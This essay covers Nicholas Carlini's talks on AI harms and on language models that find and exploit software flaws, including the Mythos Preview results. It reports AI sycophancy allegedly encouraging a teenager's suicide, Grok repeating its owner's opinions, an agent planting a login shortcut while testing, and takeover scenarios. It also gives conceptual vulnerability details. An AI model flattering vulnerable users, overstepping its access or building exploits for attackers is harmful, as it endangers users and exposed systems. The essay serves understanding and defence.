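Carlini thinks people who worry about present harms from AI and people who worry about future catastrophe should see each other as allies. He asked the audience to picture protesters outside a coal-fired power station. Some live nearby and object to the ash and soot they breathe, while others live far away and object to what coal will do to the climate over decades. Both groups want less coal burned, and neither danger makes the other less real. Their common opponents are the counter-protesters who want the power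 regardless of the harm to other people.

Carlini limited the talk to harms that arise because language models work. The distinction comes from *AI Snake Oil*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which sorts applications by whether they work and whether they do harm. Software that is supposed to recognise criminals from their faces is harmful because it doesn't work, so he left it out.

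The first harm Carlini describes comes from building the models. By his figures, one gigawatt supplies about a million American homes and New York City uses about ten gigawatts, so each ten-gigawatt data centre adds as much demand to the grid as another New York. Most estimates he found put power at under 10% of a data centre's cost. If the price of electricity doubles, an operator's total costs therefore rise by less than a tenth, but households that compete for the same supply may have to pay double too. Carlini said some consumers' bills had already more than doubled. He expects better models to make this worse, because operators will be willing to pay more to run them.

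Carlini next discussed accidents, such as a programmer connecting a model to the company's live database without checking what it does, and the model getting stuck and deleting the data. The example fits awkwardly into a talk about technology that works, and belongs there only because nobody would give a useless model access to a database. Carlini quoted the linguist Emily Bender's advice not to connect a "random text generator" to anything that interacts with the physical world, and said he would go almost that far.

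The most serious present harm in the talk comes from sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For one weekend in 2025, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything, then withdrew it. Carlini used to tell audiences that they could imagine how this might go very wrong. Then the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. Carlini said that even a refusal to answer would have been better.

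OpenAI responded that the model was safe in almost all conversations. Carlini accepted that, but said that when millions of vulnerable people use a system, even a small failure rate means someone dies. Seven more lawsuits with similar allegations followed in November. In Vienna the year before, he had argued that attackers' successes could teach researchers about accidents. If the allegations are right, these failures happened in ordinary use, without an attacker.

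Other harms in the talk depend on who controls the models. A social media company chooses which posts to promote, while a chatbot's developer can also determine what it writes. Carlini's example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which at one point answered questions about Israel and Palestine by searching for Musk's opinion and repeating it. Its developers called this unintended and said they had fixed it. Carlini also thought models were more likely to automate 90% of the work in many professions than all of the work in any one, and that companies would respond by laying off 90% of the staff. Displaced workers may eventually find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution, but he thought the short-term effects could be catastrophic.

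### Thirty tries

For software exploitation, Carlini cited results from *CyberGym* (2025), a test that researchers in Dawn Song's group at Berkeley based on 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Carlini said that the best model scored about 13% when the group wrote the paper, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had since reached 66% with thirty tries at each flaw. In a revised version of the paper, the best early result is about 20%.

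The share of flaws on which at least one of thirty attempts succeeds is a fair measure of the danger, because an attacker can run each attempted exploit and see whether it works, and the failures use only computing time. The same measure would be unfair for legal questions, since thirty different answers are little use to a client who can't tell which one is right.

It isn't a fair measure of how much the models improved, because the 13% was measured without thirty tries, and some of the rise, though it's hard to say how much, comes from the retries alone. If the tries were independent, as in Carlini's arithmetic about four tries, a 13% chance of triggering each flaw would grow to about 98% over thirty tries. But a model may trigger some flaws on nearly every try and others never, in which case retries help much less.

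Carlini also described the task as identifying bugs, but the model is told roughly what is wrong, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown flaw. Yet *CyberGym* reports that the project led to the discovery of 34 zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. Carlini predicted that models would soon both find and exploit zero-days, and by early 2026 he was demonstrating this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026). The Berkeley group has since built a broader test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to cover the whole process, from discovering a flaw to writing the fix.

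### Debuggers, uranium and extinction

Carlini has long disliked blaming software for what people do with it. In the March 2024 episode *Adversarial Machine Learning* of the podcast Oxide and Friends, he pointed out that nobody blames a debugger, a program for examining how other programs run, when someone uses it to develop an attack. At COLM he said he would never restrict access to debuggers or hammers.

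But he also supports laws that stop people from enriching uranium in their garages, even though uranium is "literally just an element". So he accepts that a tool can be dangerous enough to restrict, and the remaining question is how dangerous language models are. His test case was a biological weapon, which he had heard a specialist could probably make already. Society relies on people who train long enough to gain that skill also learning why they shouldn't use it. A model could give the skill to someone who wants to do harm but has no such training. Models still felt like tools to him, but he thought it would be irresponsible to say he would never class them with weapons.

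Carlini uses "misalignment" to mean that a model itself pursues something harmful. He put "want" in quotation marks and compared such a model to Stockfish, a chess program that has no desires, though every move it makes helps it win. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Carlini mostly disagrees with the book, but he objected to people who dismiss it as science fiction, because they would have said the same of today's models five or ten years earlier. That reply rebuts a bad argument against the book but gives no reason to believe the book. Carlini said reasonable counterarguments exist but didn't set them out, and he admitted he doesn't know how to do useful research on the problem.

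He took a similar view of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI system covers the land with factories and solar panels and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Carlini called the scenario coherent but quite unlikely. Lifland might accept that it is unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that adding detail always makes a story less likely, but that a specific story can still be worth writing. His main disagreement with Carlini is over how likely any outcome of that general kind is.

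Carlini told the COLM audience that their priorities should depend on how good models become. He would advise against working on extinction risk if he knew that progress was about to stop, but would advise working on it if he knew that models would be able to do any human job within two years. He couldn't say which would happen, as he had already written in March, but he noted that the best score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year. He distrusts the test because a question that is hard for a graduate student may not be hard for a model, but he still thought such a large increase was meaningful.

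Because people tend to explain away such surprises, he recommended writing down in advance what would change one's mind. For example, he might say that he supports the wide release of open models as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. If a model crossed that line, he would already have decided how to respond. However, the strength of this commitment depends on how "easily" is measured, which he didn't specify.

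### Whether one worry crowds out the other

The sharpest opposition to Carlini's coal-plant analogy comes from *The AI Con*, a book published the same year by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They write that people who work on current harms start from civil and human rights, while AI safety researchers "start from a place of concern about fake scenarios". If they are right, the analogy fails, because climate change is real, and calling for unity would only waste more time and money on an imaginary danger. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a milder warning in *AI Snake Oil* against letting "the bugbear of existential risk" detract from more immediate harms. Their warning can hold even if the distant risk is real, as long as attention is limited.

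Carlini gave three reasons for disagreeing. He wants to recruit people who now make models more capable, not move researchers from one kind of safety work to the other. Someone skilled at studying present harms may also be of little use on distant ones. And even if the number of safety researchers were fixed, so little sensible work has been done that, for now, progress against one kind of harm helps against the others. He conceded that this could change. For example, some people who fear extinction would like every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, which would be reasonable if everyone were about to die but authoritarian otherwise.

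Kapoor has partly changed his mind. After Carlini had spent about three hours with him and Kokotajlo, Kapoor said publicly that he regretted the word "detract". He and Narayanan have also turned to longer-term questions, and renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology to reflect the change. But their expectations still differ greatly from those of Kokotajlo's group. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo's side predicts a radical transformation within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor's side predicts gradual economic growth. Kokotajlo's side also disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea.

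Researchers at Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) wrote about the conference in *Imagining Dystopias* (2025). The article calls Carlini's appeal for cooperation "a nice sentiment" that wrongly assumes the two camps have equal support. It argues that billionaires who profit from language models fund work on existential risk, including Anthropic's, while US government cuts fall mostly on the institutions that study harm to people now. "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them," it adds. It welcomes Humanity AI, a new $500 million philanthropic programme, as a step towards correcting the imbalance.

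Carlini's case has a gap here, because his three reasons concern researchers and he didn't discuss who funds them. His second reason also strengthens this criticism. If researchers can't easily switch subjects, nobody from the better-funded camp can step in when people who study present harms lose their grants.

A second attendee, in CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025), complained about the conference as a whole without naming Carlini. When a speaker at another session asked who thought AI would not replace all the important economic parts of society, only this attendee raised a hand. The attendee argues that people who talk about future risk sometimes ignore present harms, such as police use of biased models and chatbots that lead children to suicide. Carlini had devoted a large part of his keynote to one such death, so this criticism applies less to him than it may to others. But the attendee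 also demands enforceable laws, while Carlini had asked his listeners only to change their research.

### The question in the title

He supported that request with a rough count of the conference's papers. About 80% were on making language models better. Around 20% related to safety if he counted very generously, and about 10% if he didn't. The proportions were similar in 2024. He said that if things went badly over the next five years, it wouldn't be because too few people had worked on improving models. He didn't want to be remembered like the scientists who worked on better cigarettes in the 1950s. He had also changed his own work, and now spent about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction.

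Carlini asked listeners who found the risks fanciful to consider the promised benefits too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has justified building the models by predicting cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. Carlini suggested that anyone who takes such benefits seriously should be willing to take comparably extreme risks seriously.

Carlini said he didn't know whether language models are worth it. He told readers to bear in mind that he works for Anthropic and would gain financially if the models succeed. He added that he wouldn't work there if he thought they were definitely bad for society, and that he believed he would quit if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. He keeps working on the models because he sees "a really good chance" that they will be extremely valuable, though someone equally unsure might stop building them until the answer was clearer.

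## Talks on models that find software flaws, 2026

In November 2025 Carlini predicted that models would soon both find and exploit zero-days. On 3 March 2026, in his talk "Black-hat LLMs" at the [un]prompted conference in San Francisco, he told a security audience that they now could. The conference drew more than 700 people in person and 1,500 online, according to notes by wkandek, who attended. According to the blogger rob137, Carlini's summary slide included the words "they are getting good scarily fast". Carlini explained the work at length in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), recorded on 19 March, and discussed it again with Risky Business in April.

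### A short prompt and many runs

People had been getting useful leads on software flaws from language models for a year or more, but they had needed elaborate tooling. Carlini gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic sold to the public, little more than an isolated machine, a copy of the program, and a short request to find a security flaw. Identical runs tend to end up in the same places, so he suggested a different source file as the starting point for each one. A model had already ranked the files by how likely they were to contain anything interesting.

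He then had to separate real flaws from invented ones. Flaws that corrupt a program's memory are easy to confirm, because a standard tool can stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. If the model's input triggers that tool on a separate copy of the program, the flaw is real.

Other flaws leave the program running normally. For those, Carlini had a second copy of the model try to reproduce each report, and he checked the most serious ones by hand. Early in a session, the first copy sometimes adds a shortcut to the code so that it can log in without permission while testing. Much later, after condensing its notes several times, it comes across the shortcut and reports it as a flaw. The second copy can't reproduce that flaw because it works from a clean version of the program, without the shortcut.

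### What fuzzers miss

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it crash. Carlini wanted code that nobody could call untested, so he began with the programs in OSS-Fuzz, a project that has run fuzzers on important open-source software for years.

Some of the flaws he found there are simple but hard for a fuzzer to reach. Many protocols include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, and programs reject any message whose checksum is wrong. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion (2³²) of hitting the right 32-bit checksum, while a model can write a few lines of code to calculate it. Engineers can turn off the check in a version built for fuzzing, but they have to do this for each program.

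Finding other flaws depends on knowing what the code is for. In *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe one such flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF's code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. But GIF compression keeps a table of repeated patterns and inserts an extra code to clear the table when it fills up. Data chosen to fill the table can come out longer than it went in and overrun the memory set aside for it. A fuzzer could execute every line of the library without producing such data.

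In his talk, Carlini used the example of a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) explains how it works. One computer locks a file and gives an owner name 1,024 bytes long, which is unusual but legal. A second computer asks for the same lock. The server refuses with a 1,056-byte reply, made up of the owner's name and 32 bytes of other details. The kernel writes this reply into a 112-byte buffer, so the excess overwrites kernel memory with bytes the attacker has chosen. The programmer who added the buffer in 2003 made it big enough for messages about opening files and noted that locking would come later.

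In a Lobsters discussion of *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, one programmer objected that a fuzzer could have exposed the missing length check without understanding the protocol. They agreed that almost nobody would have found it that way, because the fuzzer would take so much effort to set up. So the advantage of models here is practical, though two decades of fuzzing and human review had missed the flaw.

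### Checking the figures

By February the Anthropic team had confirmed more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Carlini said they had run the model perhaps 20 times from each starting point, and that from some points only two of those runs found anything. A single run from one of those points would usually have found nothing.

He told the podcast that the team had also sent 122 crashing inputs to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The correct number seems to be 112, which appears in two of Anthropic's reports and in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The model went through nearly 6,000 files, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). All 112 reports described real bugs, but most had no clear security consequences. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, entries in the public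 catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and rated 14 of those flaws high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

wkandek's notes wrongly attribute the 22 CVEs to Linux. Lynch found five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini had several hundred more kernel crashes that he hadn't had time to check, and he didn't want to send the maintainers "potential slop".

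The model also found the first critical flaw on record in Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites. The flaw let a visitor without an account take over a site by SQL injection. The visitor could see only which of two errors each request produced, not the database's contents, but the model wrote a program that worked out the administrator's keys from those errors.

Some readers suspected that *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026) was an advertisement. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that Anthropic could have cherry-picked its published examples, and asked for the full list. Suspicion grew in April, when Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and restricted it to selected organisations. The security company Intel 471 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the results and were left with "Anthropic's conclusions about its own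 product".

The people who received the reports had less reason to exaggerate. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* acknowledges that AI-written bug reports had earned their bad reputation, but says Anthropic's came with small test cases engineers could verify quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes two maintainers who saw a change across all the AI reports they received. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said the reports had been junk until about a month earlier and were now good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution was warranted this time.

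Readers still have to trust Anthropic for the largest totals. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimate that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. They extrapolated partly from 198 reports reviewed by contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. To let others check later, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed findings and promised to release the corresponding documents within 135 days of telling the affected developers.

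### Better than Carlini

At [un]prompted, Carlini said that the model was a better vulnerability researcher than he was. On the podcast he explained that he meant breadth. He said he would still win if both had the same amount of time to examine 300 lines of self-contained code. But he can't read every file in the Linux kernel, so he relies on intuition about where to look. The model can look everywhere, and it doesn't matter if half the work is wasted on drivers that nobody loads. He said that about 90% of vulnerability research is matching code against known kinds of flaw. He also said that he had understood every flaw the model reported once he read the explanation, and that he had seen nothing like AlphaGo's moves that surprised human experts at the board game Go.

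Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, agreed and soon published an essay called *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. In the passages Willison quotes, Ptacek argues that models are unusually well suited to finding flaws because they already encode the known types of flaw and how large programs fit together, success is easy to test, and agents never get bored. He expected people to do much of the important work by pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

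A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* thought the model was getting too much credit, because an expert had sifted through hundreds of bogus reports to find a few real ones. Lynch replied that nobody knew how many were bogus, since even real kernel bugs take time to confirm. The evidence is better for the later model, Claude Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, it reported 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed more than 90%. At that rate, reviewers would discard few reports as false.

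Carlini's remaining advantage on short pieces of code may not have lasted either. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flawed code tracks which data has arrived by comparing 32-bit numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The comparison works when the numbers are close together, but a missing check let a sender supply one about half the range away. That number could count as both before one mark and after another, which the programmers had assumed was impossible. The system then tried to add to a list it had just emptied, and crashed.

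Finding this flaw took close reasoning about a small piece of code, which Carlini had said he could still do better than models. But this wasn't the timed contest he had described, and breadth also helped, since the run that found the flaw was one of a thousand. That run cost under $50, and the thousand together cost just under $20,000.

Carlini predicted that within a year, by March 2027, Claude would outdo any human security researcher, according to wkandek. In *Nicholas Carlini - Black-hat LLMs*, harryf reports a milder version of the prediction, "most professional security researchers". The recent trend supported Carlini, since Lynch reports that Anthropic models released six and eight months earlier could find only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 found.

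### Tools that go out of date

A harness is the code around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. Carlini thinks elaborate harnesses rarely stay useful for long. In November 2024 he wrote one for models attacking machine learning systems. He let them edit only six files and run only three commands, because with more freedom they would wreck the machine. By March 2026 those limits were holding back newer models, which tried to start jobs in the background and read code while those ran. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 40% on a scientific benchmark from Princeton. When Carlini replaced the benchmark's harness with Anthropic's general coding tool, the score rose to about 92%.

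Carlini compared harness builders to the game programmers who hand-tuned code for the 486 processor. The effort made sense if they wanted to sell the game that year, but not if it took so long that a faster chip came out first. He still saw a place for companies that make searches cheaper or combine models from several developers. He admitted that he doesn't pay for his use of the models, so he has little reason to economise.

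The Mythos Preview results support his view, because the team got them with the same simple set-up as before. But that set-up includes a way to test whether a flaw is real, and newer models haven't made such tests obsolete. Ben Asher and colleagues found that a model's repairs improve dramatically when it can check them reliably. The parts of a harness that tell the model how to work seem to become outdated much faster than the parts that check the result.

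### The backlog

Carlini also said that flaws are easier to find than to fix. An input that crashes the program proves there is a flaw, but a repair has to remove it without breaking anything users rely on. If he sent a project 500 automatic repairs, the maintainers would have to review each one almost as carefully as if they were writing it themselves. He was more hopeful about prevention, and said he wouldn't be surprised if models that review every new change could catch half of the bugs programmers add by accident.

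When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, maintainers had fully fixed less than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. That figure makes fixing look harder than it is, because the team had been testing the model for only about a month, and professional reviewers check serious reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. But the reviewers also fell behind. When Anthropic reported on its scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, they had assessed little more than a quarter of the most serious findings. In the February report, Carlini and colleagues had warned that the 90 days developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public might not be enough to fix so many flaws. In April they wrote that they might eventually have to relax their strict rules on human review.

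Well-staffed projects can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla's engineers began work on fixes within hours of the first reports in early 2026. Later, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla described fixing an unprecedented number of security bugs with the help of that model and others.

Volunteers who maintain software in their spare time can't respond like that. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, offered $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to fix flaws as well as find them, but the credits don't pay maintainers to review the results.

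Some software takes a long time to fix, however many people work on it. An unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw in the firmware most servers run on, and fixes may take months, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). Google had found the same flaw, which is further evidence that such discoveries are real.

### From flaws to working attacks

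To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into something useful, such as a way to run their own code on the victim's computer. In March, Opus 4.6 could rarely do this. Anthropic gave it the Firefox flaws and several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and it produced two working exploits. Both worked only because the team had removed protections such as the sandbox, which stops a hijacked browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini told the podcast that a person could write exploits much better and faster, but that Opus 4.6 was the first model to show any sign of this ability.

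Less than three weeks after that interview, his team published the result of the same test on Mythos Preview. The model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. In separate work it combined four flaws into a browser attack that did escape the sandbox. Carlini may have known roughly what was coming, since the team was probably already testing the new model when he spoke to the podcast, and a flaw he described there, in the video software FFmpeg, closely matches one the April report credits to Mythos Preview.

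In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. They were most concerned by the model's ability, in testing, to both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Anthropic ran another test from roughly 7,000 starting points in OSS-Fuzz programs and graded the crashes on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second step only once, while Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of what the program does, on ten targets. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight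 and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

### Worms, ransoms and old flaws

Carlini's most pessimistic comparison was with 2002 to 2004, when worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, repeatedly disrupted the internet. Developers had written a lot of software without thinking much about security, and then knowledge of how to attack it spread widely. He feared that models would spread such knowledge again.

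Carlini thought defenders would probably win eventually, by rewriting software in languages that prevent memory errors and by proving mathematically that important protocols are correct. He compared the period before that to the Industrial Revolution, which ended well but was brutal to live through. According to harryf's summary, he asked security people to start helping within months.

Safeguards on the models offer only limited help in the meantime. Carlini told the [un]prompted audience that weak safeguards stop only honest users, because attackers get round them, while very strict ones also hinder defenders. The sceptical blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* acknowledges that models can find flaws but expresses doubt that any safeguard can keep the ability from attackers, who can turn to other companies' models.

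In June, Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL, gave the best case against Carlini's fear. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he called the technology real and amazing, but said that companies generally aren't breached through zero-days, and that having five times as many, or half as many, wouldn't change much. In his view, the biggest change to company security in 15 years was Bitcoin, because it gave criminals an easy way to collect large ransoms. He added that defenders can search their own code with the same models. He worried more about attacks where models help criminals more than defenders, such as fraudulent emails tailored to one executive, which are much easier to write than to detect.

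Carlini agreed with much of this. He had told the podcast that most break-ins exploit careless settings or known flaws that someone forgot to fix, and he wasn't sure whether to worry more about those or about zero-days. He couldn't measure the danger directly, since that would mean probing strangers' computers. But in June he and others tested one part of it in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can see from the change where the flaw was, and many computers stay exposed until their owners install the fix. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that the model could build working exploits for such flaws in hours or even minutes. The Decoder notes that an attacker still has to find vulnerable machines, deliver the code and avoid detection.

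Differences in patching speed weaken Zalewski's point about symmetry. Google can find a flaw in its browser and quickly send the fix to most users. The owner of an industrial control system may have to wait months for a chance to install a fix, while an attacker now needs only hours to exploit the flaw.

One of the podcast's hosts pointed out in March that attackers are known to use very few of the flaws that browser makers catalogue each year. In the conversation with Zalewski, a host argued that attackers had plenty of zero-days before AI, so a larger supply might not lead to more attacks. But the speakers also saw a risk that gangs who now run tech-support scams would find it worthwhile to exploit flaws too, the kind of change Carlini had predicted in 2025. Intel 471 expected the number of discovered flaws to keep rising sharply during 2026 and the time before attackers exploit them to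 keep shrinking.

It is too early to say that the worms did not appear. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, on 25 November, Matthews (2026) described growing concern after recent outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere, but didn't say what caused them.
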